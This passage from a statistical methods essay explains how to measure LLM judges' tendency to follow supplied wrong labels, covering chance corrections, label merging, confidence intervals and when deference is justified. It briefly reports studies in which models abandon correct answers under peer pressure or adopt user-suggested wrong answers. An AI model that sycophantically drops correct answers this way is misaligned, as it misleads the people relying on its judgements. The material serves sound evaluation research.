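Near-synonyms cause a different error. Suppose a label list contains "calm" and the tester adds "neutral". K rises, so a chance level based on the number of labels falls. But if the tester supplies "neutral" for calm clips, the judge would often have given that answer anyway, so the true chance level for those clips is high. If the tester supplies "calm" for a sad clip and the judge answers "neutral", the supplied label may well have influenced the judge, but F does not count that answer as a repeat.

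### Ordered scales

Ratings from 1 to 5 are labels too, and judges mostly confuse neighbouring ones. Suppose a judge sees items whose true rating is 3 and gives 3 on 70% of them, 2 on 15% and 4 on 15%. Its error rate e is 0.30, so e/(K − 1) is 0.075. But the no-label rate is 0.15 if the tester supplies a 4, and 0 if the tester supplies a 5. So even a tester who knows the judge's error rate can't give one chance level for all wrong ratings.

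Exact repeats also miss part of the effect. A judge that would have given a 2 might see a 5 and settle on a 3 or 4, which is a clear influence that leaves F at 0. A better measure for ordered scales is how far the average rating moves towards the supplied one:

(average with the label − average without it) / (supplied rating − average without it)

If the average rating is 2.4 without a label and 3.7 with a supplied 5, the result is (3.7 − 2.4)/(5 − 2.4) = 0.50. A judge that copied the 5 on half the items and a judge that moved halfway to 5 on every item would both score 0.50, although F would be at least 0.50 for the first and might be 0 for the second. The measure runs from 0 for no influence to 1 for full copying, regardless of the number of points on the scale. It treats the steps between ratings as equal, and the tester should calculate it separately for supplied ratings that are too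 high and too low. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, is an alternative, but its value depends on how much credit the researcher gives.

Judges can also use two scales differently when both have the same number of points. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the same sentences for sentiment and toxicity on four scales, then converted all ratings to a range of 1 to 7. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average deviation from human ratings by up to 0.93 points. Two of the scales, 1 to 7 and −3 to 3, have seven points each, yet judges using the −3 to 3 scale overrated toxicity in particular, by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges read the zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Some of their prompts included rated example sentences, but none gave a rating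 for the sentence being judged. The no-label rate can therefore differ between two scales with the same K.

### What happens when labels are merged

A tester might try to make two tasks comparable by merging labels until both have the same number. Warrens worked out how merging affects S. In his main example, two neurologists sorted 149 patients by how likely each patient was to have multiple sclerosis, using the categories certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or worse.

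| Categories merged | Categories left | Observed agreement | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 43% | 0.239 |
| Certain with probable | 3 | 68% | 0.527 |
| Certain with doubtful | 3 | 46% | 0.185 |
| Certain with probable, possible with doubtful | 2 | 74% | 0.490 |
| Certain with possible, probable with doubtful | 2 | 54% | 0.087 |

Merging two categories never lowers observed agreement, because it removes any disagreements between them, but it also raises the chance level. S increases only if those disagreements make up more than (1 − P)/(n − 1)² of all items, where n is the number of categories and P is the observed agreement, both before merging. Here the threshold is 0.57/9, or about 6% of patients. The neurologists split between certain and probable on 25.5% of patients, so merging those two more than doubles S, while merging certain and doubtful lowers it because they split that way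 on under 3%.

At least one way of merging categories always raises S, and in another of Warrens's examples, merging any two of the three categories raises it from 0.55 to 0.60. Merging leaves S unchanged on average only if all the new groups contain the same number of old categories. Even then, individual results vary widely, as the two-category rows show. A researcher who chooses the groups after seeing the answers can therefore usually find some that give a higher score. S also rises when the researcher adds categories that nobody uses, so it has no fixed relationship with K.

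In a wrong-label test, merging can also put the true label and the supplied label in the same group. With the permutation used earlier, the tester supplies "fear" for anger clips. If the tester then merges anger and fear, the supplied label is no longer wrong for these clips, and every correct answer counts as a repeat.

The next table shows the example of 100 clips after this merger, assuming that the judge behaves the same way on all four emotions and divides its remaining errors evenly between the other two labels.

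| Labels and clips | F | b | Corrected with 1/(K − 1) | Corrected with 1/K | Corrected with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labels, 100 clips | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Three labels, 100 clips | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Three labels, without the 25 anger clips | 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.16 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The judge's answers are identical in every row, but the count-based rates change considerably, while the measured-baseline rate barely changes. In the two-part model, the measured-baseline rate wouldn't change at all, because a judge that adopts "fear" also matches the merged label, and merging changes b along with F. The tester should still drop the anger clips, since they no longer contain a wrong label.

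This applies only to merging answers the judge has already given. The judge may answer differently if its prompt contains the shorter list of labels.

### Accuracy and plausibility

Tasks with different numbers of labels usually differ in other ways too. In the speech audit, the four languages were far easier to recognise than the eight emotions, so a difference between the two tasks can't be attributed to the number of labels.

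Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, provide evidence about how much these other differences matter. When a model had answered a question correctly alone, they told it that four peers agreed on a wrong answer. Across 23 open models, the average rate of switching to that answer was 22.8% on MMLU, a broad test with four options, and 54.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions that also has four options. The rate was highest, at 71.0%, on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts and offers no options. SimpleQA should have had the lowest rate if more possible answers made a wrong one harder to accept.

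Accuracy explains the pattern better. More accurate models gave up fewer correct answers, with a correlation of −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, averaged over models, the correlation between accuracy and switching was −0.92. The number of options can't be responsible for that correlation, because every subject has four. The plausibility of the peers' wrong answers may also contribute to the gap between datasets. In the multiple-choice tests, a fixed rule picked the wrong option regardless of how convincing it was, whereas for SimpleQA another model wrote a plausible wrong answer to each question.

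Guessing is also part of the explanation. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that about 12% of correct answers on MMLU were lucky guesses, and up to 57% on GPQA. A model would be expected to give up a guess more easily than other correct answers. To exclude guesses, they kept only the answers that a model had also maintained against a single wrong peer. For these answers, the switching rate against four peers was 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. The gap between the two tests shrank but didn't close. This filter also removes answers that weren't guesses but that the model gave up easily, so the lower rates don't measure the effect of guessing alone.

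Count-based corrections themselves make scores depend on a judge's accuracy, because they understate a label's influence on accurate judges. If two judges each adopt 30% of wrong labels on a four-label task, but one gives the assigned label unaided on 1% of items and the other on 20%, the 1/K version gives the accurate judge 0.08 and the weaker one 0.25. If the accurate judge is weak on another task, its score will rise there, and a tester could easily attribute the rise to the different number of labels.

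An older measure had a similar problem. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without writing out its reasoning, and took unchanged answers as a sign that the reasoning was not needed. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, 2024) found that some weak models gave the same answer only because they favoured one option letter. To correct for this, they divided the measure by how often a model keeps the same letter when the options are shuffled. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original measure and 74% of the variation in the corrected one. They concluded that the rate of changed answers is a poor test of whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer.

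The division may account for part of that link. A model that always answers "A" gives the same letter with or without reasoning and after every shuffle, so its normalised score is 1. A model that is always right also gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but when four options are shuffled at random, the right answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time. Its normalised score is therefore about 4, or about 5 with five options. The formula makes the score rise with accuracy, and the score's upper end increases with K. Bentham and colleagues' result is still a good reason to plot any corrected rate against accuracy, but a strong correlation could come from the models or from the formula.

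Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, derive an explicit link between K, accuracy and a different kind of flip rate. They ask each multiple-choice question K times, rotating the options so that each appears once in every position, and count the questions on which the model's choice changes. If average accuracy is A, the model gives K(1 − A) wrong answers per question on average. A question on which the choice changes must include at least one of them, so

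share of questions that flip ≤ min(1, K(1 − A))

At 95% accuracy, at most 10% of questions can flip with two options, 20% with four and 50% with ten. The limit rises with the number of options because each question has more chances to go wrong. In tests of 41 models on 12 benchmarks, the rank correlation between accuracy and the flip rate was −0.95, and the link also held where the limit had no effect.

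This limit doesn't apply to F, because a judge that is always right on its own could still copy every wrong label. But a wrong-label test has the same problem if the tester supplies each of the K − 1 wrong labels in turn and counts the items on which the judge copies at least one. A judge that copies each wrong label with a probability of 10%, independently, would copy at least one on 27% of items with four labels and on 52% with eight. The average over all the runs is 10% in both cases, so the tester should report that instead.

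Chance-corrected scores for ordinary judging tasks don't transfer between benchmarks either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 LLM judges with human labels on three benchmarks. On average, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Part of the MT-Bench gap is questionable, because the agreement figure leaves out items that people called ties and the kappa probably includes them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511 would imply a chance agreement of 0.69 if both came from the same items, which is far too high for two or three evenly used labels. To compare tasks, every figure must treat ties the same way.

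### Changing K on the same items

To isolate the effect of K, a tester can keep the clips and their wrong labels fixed and change only the rest of the list. The shortest list for each clip contains only its true label and assigned wrong label. A four-label list adds two labels, and an eight-label list adds another four. The judge labels every clip with each list, once with the wrong label supplied and once without it. The order of the labels should vary between clips but stay the same in both runs. For 100 clips and three list lengths, this takes 600 calls.

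The judge needs to be run without a supplied label at each list length, because a shorter list rules out some answers and so makes the task easier. Suppose that the judge adopts 30% of wrong labels regardless of list length. Suppose also that, without a supplied label, it gives the assigned wrong label on 20% of clips with two labels, 15% with four and 10% with eight, because the added labels attract some of its errors. F then falls from 0.44 to 0.41 to 0.37, while the corrected rate with 1/K as the chance level rises from −0.12 to 0.21 to 0.28. A tester would conclude from F that longer lists make the judge less likely to adopt wrong labels, but from the count-based rate that they make it more likely to. Correcting with the measured baseline gives 0.30 for all three lists.

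If the measured-baseline rate changes with K, the longer list has probably changed how much the judge relies on the label. The tester should then repeat the experiment with two sets of added labels, one that the judge could easily mistake for the correct label and one that it could not. If only the first set changes the rate, the cause is the difficulty of the choice, not the length of the list.

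No published study seems to have varied the number of options while supplying a wrong label. Several have measured how the number of options affects accuracy, and the effects they found range from negligible to very large.

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked five models to find the one misspelled sentence among 4 to 100 Korean sentences. Every list length used the same 30 misspelled sentences, each with 1,000 random draws of correct sentences. Scores were corrected for a chance rate of 1/K, where K is the number of sentences in the list, so that guessing would average 0 at any length. When the list grew from 4 sentences to 100, the corrected score of EXAONE-4.0-32B fell from 0.75 to 0.13. When the added sentences came only from an easier pool, it fell from nearly 1 to 0.71. Gemini-3-Pro-preview fell from 0.98 to 0.86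 with the full pool and barely changed with the easier one. The correction removed the effect of guessing, but longer lists could still lower scores, by an amount that depended on the model and the kind of sentences added.

Long lists also changed how the weaker models made mistakes. With 100 sentences from the full pool, EXAONE's choices fell among the first ten sentences 31 percentage points more often than the right answers did, and HyperCLOVAX-Think's did so 53 points more often. If a judge does the same with a long label list, it will match wrong labels near the top far more often than 1/K, whether or not the tester supplies them.

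Even when the list of options is short, lengthening it lowers accuracy more for some models than for others. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions with one, two or three wrong options, and accuracy fell with each added option. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the smallest version of Qwen 2.5 in the study lost 14 percentage points when a second wrong option was added and 7 more with a third, close to the 17 and 8 that random guessing would lose. The 72-billion-parameter version lost 7 and 4. On harder questions from published clinical cases, the larger model lost about 10 and 7, so its size helped less.

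Other studies report weaker effects from adding options. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) reports that adding wrong options to a set of hard exam questions reduced accuracy only slightly for most models, but more for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compares versions of the same questions with 5 and 11 options. The difference was not significant for GPT-4o or the Llama models on school mathematics problems, but it was significant for every model on a set of simple reasoning puzzles. A model that works out the answer before considering the options should be little affected by their number.

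The number of options a model sees in training may also matter. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained models on questions with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 options, keeping the right answer and drawing the others at random. The models did best on tests with the same number of options as in training, and did worse as the mismatch grew. A judge might be less accurate on a list of twenty labels partly because it rarely saw lists that long in training. No formula based on K alone could correct for all these effects, since they differ between models and tasks even when K is the same.

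### Why benchmark scores are easier to rescale

The problem is simpler for benchmarks that combine many tasks. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, rescales each task's scores using a low reference score, often that of random guessing, and a high one. The 2024 version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard did much the same, setting random guessing to 0 and a perfect result to 100. A model that got 40% of questions right would score 20 on a test with four options and 33 on a test with ten. The leaderboard set results below the guessing level to 0, as the 2026 formula for judges does.

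For accuracy, 1/K is the right zero point. Someone who picks at random from K options will be right on 1/K of questions on average, no matter how hard the questions are or how implausible the wrong options are. The leaderboard can therefore use the same baseline for every model on a given test.

In a wrong-label test, a corrected rate of zero has to represent a judge that ignores the supplied label but still knows something about the item. Two judges on the same task can therefore need very different baselines, so the tester has to measure a baseline for each judge on each task. To average over tasks, the tester should correct each task's rate first, because pooling F and b before correcting gives more weight to tasks on which the judge chooses the assigned wrong label less often when it hasn't been shown that label.

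Rescaling aligns only the two ends of a scale, as the Korean spelling test showed for accuracy. If the measured-baseline rate is 0.30 on both four languages and eight emotions, the wrong label captured the same share of the answers it could have changed in each task, but the two labels may not have been equally tempting. It is safer to compare two judges on both tasks, using the same items and wrong labels. If one has corrected rates of 0.10 on languages and 0.30 on emotions, and the other has 0.30 on both, the second follows wrong labels more than the first on languages but not on emotions. That conclusion holds even if the emotion labels were harder to resist, because both judges saw the same ones.

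## How much data does a comparison need?

A corrected rate is an estimate that would vary somewhat from one sample of items to another. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the value that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Correcting for chance increases the standard error by an amount that depends on the chance level.

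### What the division does to the error

When the chance level c is a fixed number, subtracting it from F adds no uncertainty, but dividing by 1 − c stretches the uncertainty that is already there:

standard error of the corrected rate = √(F(1 − F)/n) / (1 − c)

where n is the number of items. For F = 0.30 on 240 items, the standard error of F is 0.030. The table shows the effect of the correction with c = 1/(K − 1). Its last column gives the number of items that would make the corrected rate as precise as the raw rate is with 240.

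| Number of labels, K | Corrected rate | Standard error | 95% interval | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.40 | 0.059 | −0.52 to −0.28 | 960 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.044 | −0.14 to 0.04 | 540 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.035 | 0.12 to 0.25 | 327 |

The stretching matters when the two rates come from tasks with different K, because the task with fewer labels then contributes more of the noise. It doesn't affect a comparison of two judges on one task with the same fixed c. It also doesn't make it harder to tell whether F is above c, because the distance between them grows by the same factor as the noise.

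### When the baseline is an estimate too

The no-label rate b has a sampling error of its own. With a as the corrected rate, the approximate variance (the square of the standard error) is

[Var(F) + (1 − a)² Var(b) − 2(1 − a) Cov(F, b)] / (1 − b)²

This comes from the delta method, which treats the formula as a straight line near the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same method for a different correction. They adjust the share of answers a judge marks correct, using error rates estimated from human-labelled items. Their variance has no covariance term because the labelled items are separate from the items being evaluated.

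In a wrong-label test, both runs can use the same items, and the covariance between their results reduces the error. In the example of 100 clips, F was 0.40, b was 0.15 and the judge gave the assigned label in both runs on 13 clips. The covariance is (0.13 − 0.40 × 0.15)/100 = 0.0007, and the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.053. If the two runs used different clips, the standard error would be 0.065, and each run would need about 148 clips to bring it down to 0.053.

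Measuring b on the same clips is better even than knowing its exact long-run value, which would give 0.058. A sample that happens to contain many confusing clips raises F, and the run without labels shows how many it contains.

If the judge always repeats its unaided answer when it ignores the label, the variance simplifies to a(1 − a) / (n(1 − b)). This is the variance of a proportion measured only on the items where the judge would not have given the label unaided.

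The compliance test shows the gain on real verdicts. Kapetanovic and colleagues report an interval from 3.65 to 11.42 points for the rise in repeats in Group B. Two separate samples of 219 messages with the same rates would have given an interval of about 0.6 to 14.0. Such samples would have needed almost three times as many messages to match the published precision.

### Resampling items

A bootstrap gives an interval without the variance formula. The tester draws 100 clips at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn clip is kept together with all of the judge's answers to it, with and without the label. The tester calculates F, b and the corrected rate from this new sample, repeats the procedure 10,000 times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

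The tester should resample clips rather than individual answers. Running the judge ten times on each of 100 clips produces 1,000 answers, but if the judge repeats its answer for each clip every time, the extra 900 add no information. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would still shrink the calculated standard error of F from 0.049 to 0.015.

In the numerical part of their study, Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 valid scores on only 20 texts and computed intervals by resampling the texts. For Claude-4.5-Sonnet, metadata with an earlier score lowered the average rating by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.14. Judging from the published effect size, an interval that treated every score as independent would have run from about 0.66 to 0.76. That narrower interval would describe the effect on those 20 texts well, but it would be of little use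 for predicting the effect on another text.

Items can also come in groups, such as clips from the same speaker. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) tests emotion recognition on two collections, one with 4,900 clips from 91 speakers and the other with 10,073 clips from 10. It resamples by speaker, keeping all of a speaker's clips and prompt variants together. The speech audit's 240 emotion clips come from a collection with 24 actors, so there are about ten clips per actor if all the actors appear. If the judge's results on two clips of the same actor had a correlation of 0.1, the formula for correlated judges would give an effective sample size of 240/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 126 clips. A bootstrap over speakers accounts for this correlation, but it is unreliable with as few as ten speakers.

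Resampling also fails when an event never occurs. Gemini-3-Flash repeated no wrong language labels in the audit, so every resample would give F = 0 and the interval would have no width. Lee, Zeng and colleagues avoid this in their intervals by adding about two successes and two failures to the counts for the main rate. For 0 repeats in 240, this gives an upper limit of about 0.02.

### A comparison of four labels with eight

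Park and colleagues publish no intervals for their follow rates, but a reader can work them out roughly. With the wrong label after the question, Audio-Flamingo-3 has a raw rate of 0.41 on eight emotions and 0.60 on four languages. The published corrected rates are 0.31 and 0.39. Assuming 240 clips for each task, their standard errors are 0.037 and 0.047. The clips differ between the tasks, so the squared errors add up:

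√(0.037² + 0.047²) = 0.060

With the published correction, the difference is 0.08, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.20, so it is unclear whether the judge follows wrong language labels more.

With e/(K − 1) as the chance level, the rates are 0.38 and 0.60, a difference of 0.22 with an interval from 0.13 to 0.31. Even if shared speakers halved the effective number of clips, the interval would widen only to about 0.09 to 0.34. The emotion rate of 0.38 assumes evenly spread errors, but no value of b could raise it above the raw 0.41. The gap is therefore at least about 0.19, ignoring sampling error, and the published correction hid most of it.

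Smaller gaps take far more data. Suppose the true corrected rates are 0.30 and 0.40, b is 0.10 on both tasks, and the judge's answers are stable. The tester needs about 400 items per task, or 1,600 calls across both tasks and both runs, for an 80% chance that the interval for the gap excludes zero. A gap of 0.05 would take about 1,500 items per task. Testing whether two judges differ more on one task than on the other involves four rates and could take up to twice as many items if the judges' errors are unrelated.

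### Above chance by luck

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, warned researchers who classify brain signals that a chance level of 1/K for K classes is exact only with infinitely many samples. When they trained classifiers on small samples of random noise with arbitrary labels, accuracy sometimes reached 70% with two classes and 50% with four.

Their remedy is a threshold that depends on sample size. With four classes, a result must exceed 40% for 20 samples, 32% for 100 and 28.2% for 500 to be significant at the 5% level. With eight classes, the thresholds are 25%, 18% and 15%. A judge with F = 0.30 on 100 clips and four labels has a corrected rate of 0.07 with 1/K as the chance level, but a judge that ignored the label and guessed could easily reach the same rate.

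These thresholds assume a known chance level and independent samples. When the baseline is b, the tester can instead count the items that moved to the supplied label and those that moved away from it. A label with no influence should produce about as many moves in each direction, but in the 100-clip example, 27 clips moved to it and 2 moved away. Combrisson and Jerbi also recommend permutation tests, which need fewer assumptions. The tester would swap each clip's two answers for about half the clips, chosen at random, then recalculate F − b, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. If clips share speakers, the tester should swap all of a speaker's answers together.

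### Setting negative results to zero

If a judge's true follow rate equals chance, about half of the estimates fall below zero. The 2026 formula replaces these with zero but leaves the positive ones unchanged, which raises the average from zero to 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, standard errors when the errors are roughly normal.

With 1/(K − 1) as the chance level, the corrected rate of a judge at chance has a standard error of 1/√((K − 2)n). If negative rates are clipped to zero, the average reported rate on 240 items would be 0.026 with three labels, 0.018 with four and 0.011 with eight. These figures double with 60 items. This small bias makes a judge at chance look slightly more suggestible on the task with fewer labels, and averaging the clipped rates of many judges doesn't remove it. The bias shrinks quickly as the true rate rises, and is only about 0.08 standard errors when the true rate is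 one standard error above chance. Testers can avoid it by keeping negative values in every calculation, including the bootstrap.

### Picking the worst position

A larger bias comes from testing a label in several prompt positions and reporting only the highest follow rate. The speech audit tested four positions. If all four true rates were the same and the errors independent, the highest estimate would exceed the true rate by an average of 1.03 standard errors. For a judge at chance on 240 items with four labels, the average corrected rate would then be about 0.05 instead of 0. Clipping adds little because the highest of four estimates is rarely negative.

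The positions share the same clips and the same judge, so their errors are probably correlated. If every pair of positions had a correlation of ρ, the bias would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which would reduce it to about 0.73 standard errors at ρ = 0.5. The bias also shrinks when one position is truly much worse than the others. Luck can't explain Audio-Flamingo-3's rate of 0.89 for language labels in the rubric, since its rate at the next-highest position was 0.60. Luck is a more plausible explanation for its highest rate on emotion, 0.41, because another position gave 0.33.

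The gap between the highest and lowest positions, which Park and colleagues treat as a sign that position matters, has twice the bias. If the four true rates were equal and each estimate had a standard error of 0.03, the gap would still average about 0.06. GPT-Audio's gap of 0.54 is much larger than that, but a gap of 0.05 would not be evidence that position matters.

*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) addresses the same problem for researchers who try many prompts and report the best accuracy. It compares that accuracy with the expected best accuracy among equally many random guessers. If X is the number of correct answers from one guesser, the probability that none of t independent guessers gets more than k correct is Pr(X ≤ k)ᵗ, which can be used to calculate the expected maximum. With 100 two-choice questions, trying ten prompts raises the baseline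 from 0.50 to 0.575. With 1,000 questions, the same increase would take more than 10,000 prompts.

One study tested six language models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts each time. Of 255 results that beat ordinary chance, 56 (22%) did not beat the stronger baseline. This was less common in published results that used only ten prompts per task, where 3.3% of above-chance results on one set of tasks and 6.0% on another did not beat the stronger baseline.

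With four positions, 100 clips and a chance level of 0.25, the stronger baseline for the highest follow rate would be about 0.29. This baseline is somewhat too strict if the positions are correlated, and Yauney and Mimno note that dependence between classifiers makes significance tests harder. A simpler remedy is to choose the worst position on half of the clips and estimate its rate on the other half. This removes the selection bias but makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

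### A baseline for every pair of labels

A single overall b does not need more items as K grows. But a tester who wants to know whether a judge follows "fear" on sad clips more than "joy" on angry ones needs a separate F and b for each combination of true label and wrong label supplied. There are K(K − 1) combinations, which is 12 with four labels, 56 with eight and 380 with twenty.

One run without labels provides all the baselines, because each answer shows which wrong label, if any, the judge chose. The labelled runs must test each clip with every wrong label. With 30 clips per true label, the whole test takes 30K² calls for K labels, which is 480 for four labels, 1,920 for eight and 12,000 for twenty. Even with that many calls, a follow rate of 0.40 for one pair of true and wrong labels has a standard error of 0.09. The speech audit's fixed permutation covered only 8 of the 56 emotion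 pairs.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues face the same growth when they extend their correction beyond two categories. They need the probability of each verdict for each true category, and they invert the resulting K × K table to recover the true mix of categories. In a simulation with six grades for conference papers, they estimated the table from 200 items and corrected a judge's verdicts on 1,000 others. The true number of "weak accept" papers was 250. The uncorrected count averaged 311.7 over ten runs, with a standard error of 2.4, and the corrected count averaged 264.5, with a standard error of 11.8. For "weak reject", with a true count of 300, the correction moved the average from 321.6 to 279.9, so the corrected average was about as far off as before and noisier.

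When there are many categories or some are rare, the suggested remedies are to merge categories or to assume that the judge only confuses neighbouring grades. That assumption makes sense for a rating scale, but emotions and languages have no order, so a tester would have to decide in advance which labels the judge is likely to confuse.

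## Does a high corrected rate mean a bad judge?

A high corrected follow rate shows that wrong labels strongly influence a judge, but not that following labels is a mistake. Every label in the test is wrong, whereas in ordinary use most labels are right and the judge can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. Whether it should follow labels depends on how accurate their source is compared with the judge.

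### When the label is better evidence than the judge

Suppose a judge chooses among eight equally common emotions and is right on 47% of clips unaided, like Gemini-3-Flash in the speech audit. Its labels come from a classifier that is right 80% of the time, like the emotion classifier in the same audit. On one clip the judge hears anger, but the label is "fear". If the two make their errors independently and spread them evenly over the seven wrong labels, Bayes' rule compares how probable this pair of answers is under each explanation:

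- if the emotion is fear, 0.80 × 0.53/7 = 0.061
- if the emotion is anger, 0.47 × 0.20/7 = 0.013

The odds favour the classifier's label by about 4.5 to 1. Both labels could also be wrong, so the probabilities are about 70% for fear, 15% for anger and 15% for the other six emotions together.

The sevens cancel, so the odds between the two labels don't depend on K. If the source is right with probability s and the judge with probability p,

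odds in favour of the source's label = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − p) / p]

These odds favour whichever of the two is more accurate. If a judge recognises four languages with 99% accuracy and the source is right 80% of the time, the odds are about 25 to 1 in favour of the judge's own answer.

A judge using only these averages should therefore adopt every emotion label, for a corrected rate of 1, and no language labels, for a corrected rate of 0. By this standard, Gemini-3-Flash's published rate of 0.63 on emotion isn't excessive. Audio-Flamingo-3's rate of 0.89 on languages is harder to defend, because it recognises 99% of them unaided and should defer only to a more accurate source. The audit's language classifier was right on every clip, so following it would have caused no errors, but a label alone doesn't indicate how accurate its source is.

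A good judge would also consider how sure it is of each clip. If it is 90% sure of anger and divides the other 10% evenly among the remaining emotions, anger is still 2.25 times as likely as fear after the same classifier labels the clip "fear". The judge should adopt labels on clips it is unsure about and resist them on clear ones, which would put its corrected rate between 0 and 1.

The calculation also assumes that the judge and the classifier make errors independently. If they tend to succeed on the same clips, so that both are right on 42% of all clips instead of 38%, the odds in favour of the classifier's label rise to 0.38/0.05, or 7.6 to 1. Overruling the classifier is then even less justified, because the judge is seldom right when the classifier is wrong.

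### How models weigh a source

Recent models respond to how reliable a source appears. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four of them multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The models chose that option more often when the claim came from a credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user, and more often as the prompt raised the source's stated accuracy. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a change of answer is justified depends on the evidence available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right.

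A low follow rate can also be a fault. In another comparison, half of the claims were correct and would have fixed a model's mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the answers users suggested, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 would do much better on a wrong-label test, but partly because it ignores good evidence as well as bad. Prompts that warned models against deferring to users also made them less willing to accept answers from credible sources, which a tester who looked only at F would count as an improvement.

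Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, offer a way to tell whether a model has moved too far or not far enough. They ask it how probable an outcome is before and after it sees some evidence, and how probable that evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should have reached from its own estimates. For example, a judge might give fear a probability of 0.30 before it sees a "fear" label, and believe that the label's source is right 80% of the time with evenly spread errors. The label should raise the probability to

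0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20/7) = 0.92

A judge that reports 0.99 has given the label too much weight, and one that reports 0.60 has given it too little. This test can be run without knowing the correct answers, but it checks only whether the judge's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a judge that treats a poor classifier as fully reliable could still pass.

### More accurate, but less independent

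Gemini-3-Flash's emotion results show how following labels affects accuracy in ordinary use. When the label placed before the question was correct, the model's accuracy was 0.96. It repeated 68% of wrong labels, so its accuracy with those was at most 0.32. If 80% of labels are right and these rates still hold, its overall accuracy is between 0.77 (0.80 × 0.96) and 0.83 (0.77 + 0.20 × 0.32).

Seeing the labels therefore adds at least 30 points to the judge's unaided accuracy of 0.47. But the classifier's labels alone have an accuracy of 0.80, so the judge adds at most 3 points and might lose 3. Gemini-3-Flash repeated 85% of wrong labels when the label was in the system instruction, which limits its accuracy to at most 0.80, so the judge adds nothing there.

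The judge's value as a check on the classifier also changes. The table covers 100 clips, 80 of which have correct labels. The middle column assumes that errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong emotions.

| | Judge doesn't see the label | Judge sees the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clips on which the judge agrees with the label | 39 | 90 |
| Share of those labels that are right | 96% | 85% |
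| Wrong labels that the judge disputes, out of 20 | 18 or 19 | 6 |
| Correct labels that the judge disputes, out of 80 | 42 | 3 |

As in the earlier example of a classifier and a judge, agreement means less when the judge has seen the label. The judge also misses about two-thirds of the classifier's errors. It rarely objects, but about two-thirds of its objections are justified, compared with 30% when it can't see the label. Someone who can review only ten clips would find more errors by starting with these objections, but someone who needs to find most of the errors should hide the labels from the judge.

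A developer can keep the two sources of evidence separate by hiding the label from the judge and comparing their answers afterwards. Using the classifier's label on every clip is still 80% accurate, but the developer also knows that the 39 labels that match the judge's answers are 96% reliable and the other 61 only 70%.

References affect text judges in a similar way. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, asked 11 open models to choose the better of two responses. Adding a GPT-4o response as a reference raised the judges' average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1% and their agreement with each other from 76.6% to 81.4%. They agreed more partly because they were right more often, but judges that share a reference can also share its mistakes. When the prompt told them only to choose the response closer to the reference, their accuracy was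 77.7%, so they did slightly better when they also used their own judgement.

### Errors that a real classifier makes

The audit assigned wrong emotions by a fixed permutation, so a wrong label could be obviously unsuitable for the clip. A real classifier is more likely to make mistakes on ambiguous clips and to choose an emotion that resembles the right one. The judge is probably less sure of those clips too, and may follow the wrong label more often.

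The compliance test fits this pattern. The corrected rate was 0.46 for real errors and 0.08 for random ones, but the real errors came from messages that were also harder for the judge.

If Gemini-3-Flash repeated 90% of the emotion classifier's real errors instead of 68%, its overall accuracy would be at most 0.79, slightly below the classifier's. It would dispute only 2 of the 20 wrong labels.

### When the instructions are to follow

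Many grading prompts tell the judge to mark an answer correct if it matches the reference. A judge that follows a wrong reference is then obeying the prompt, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment with false reference answers.

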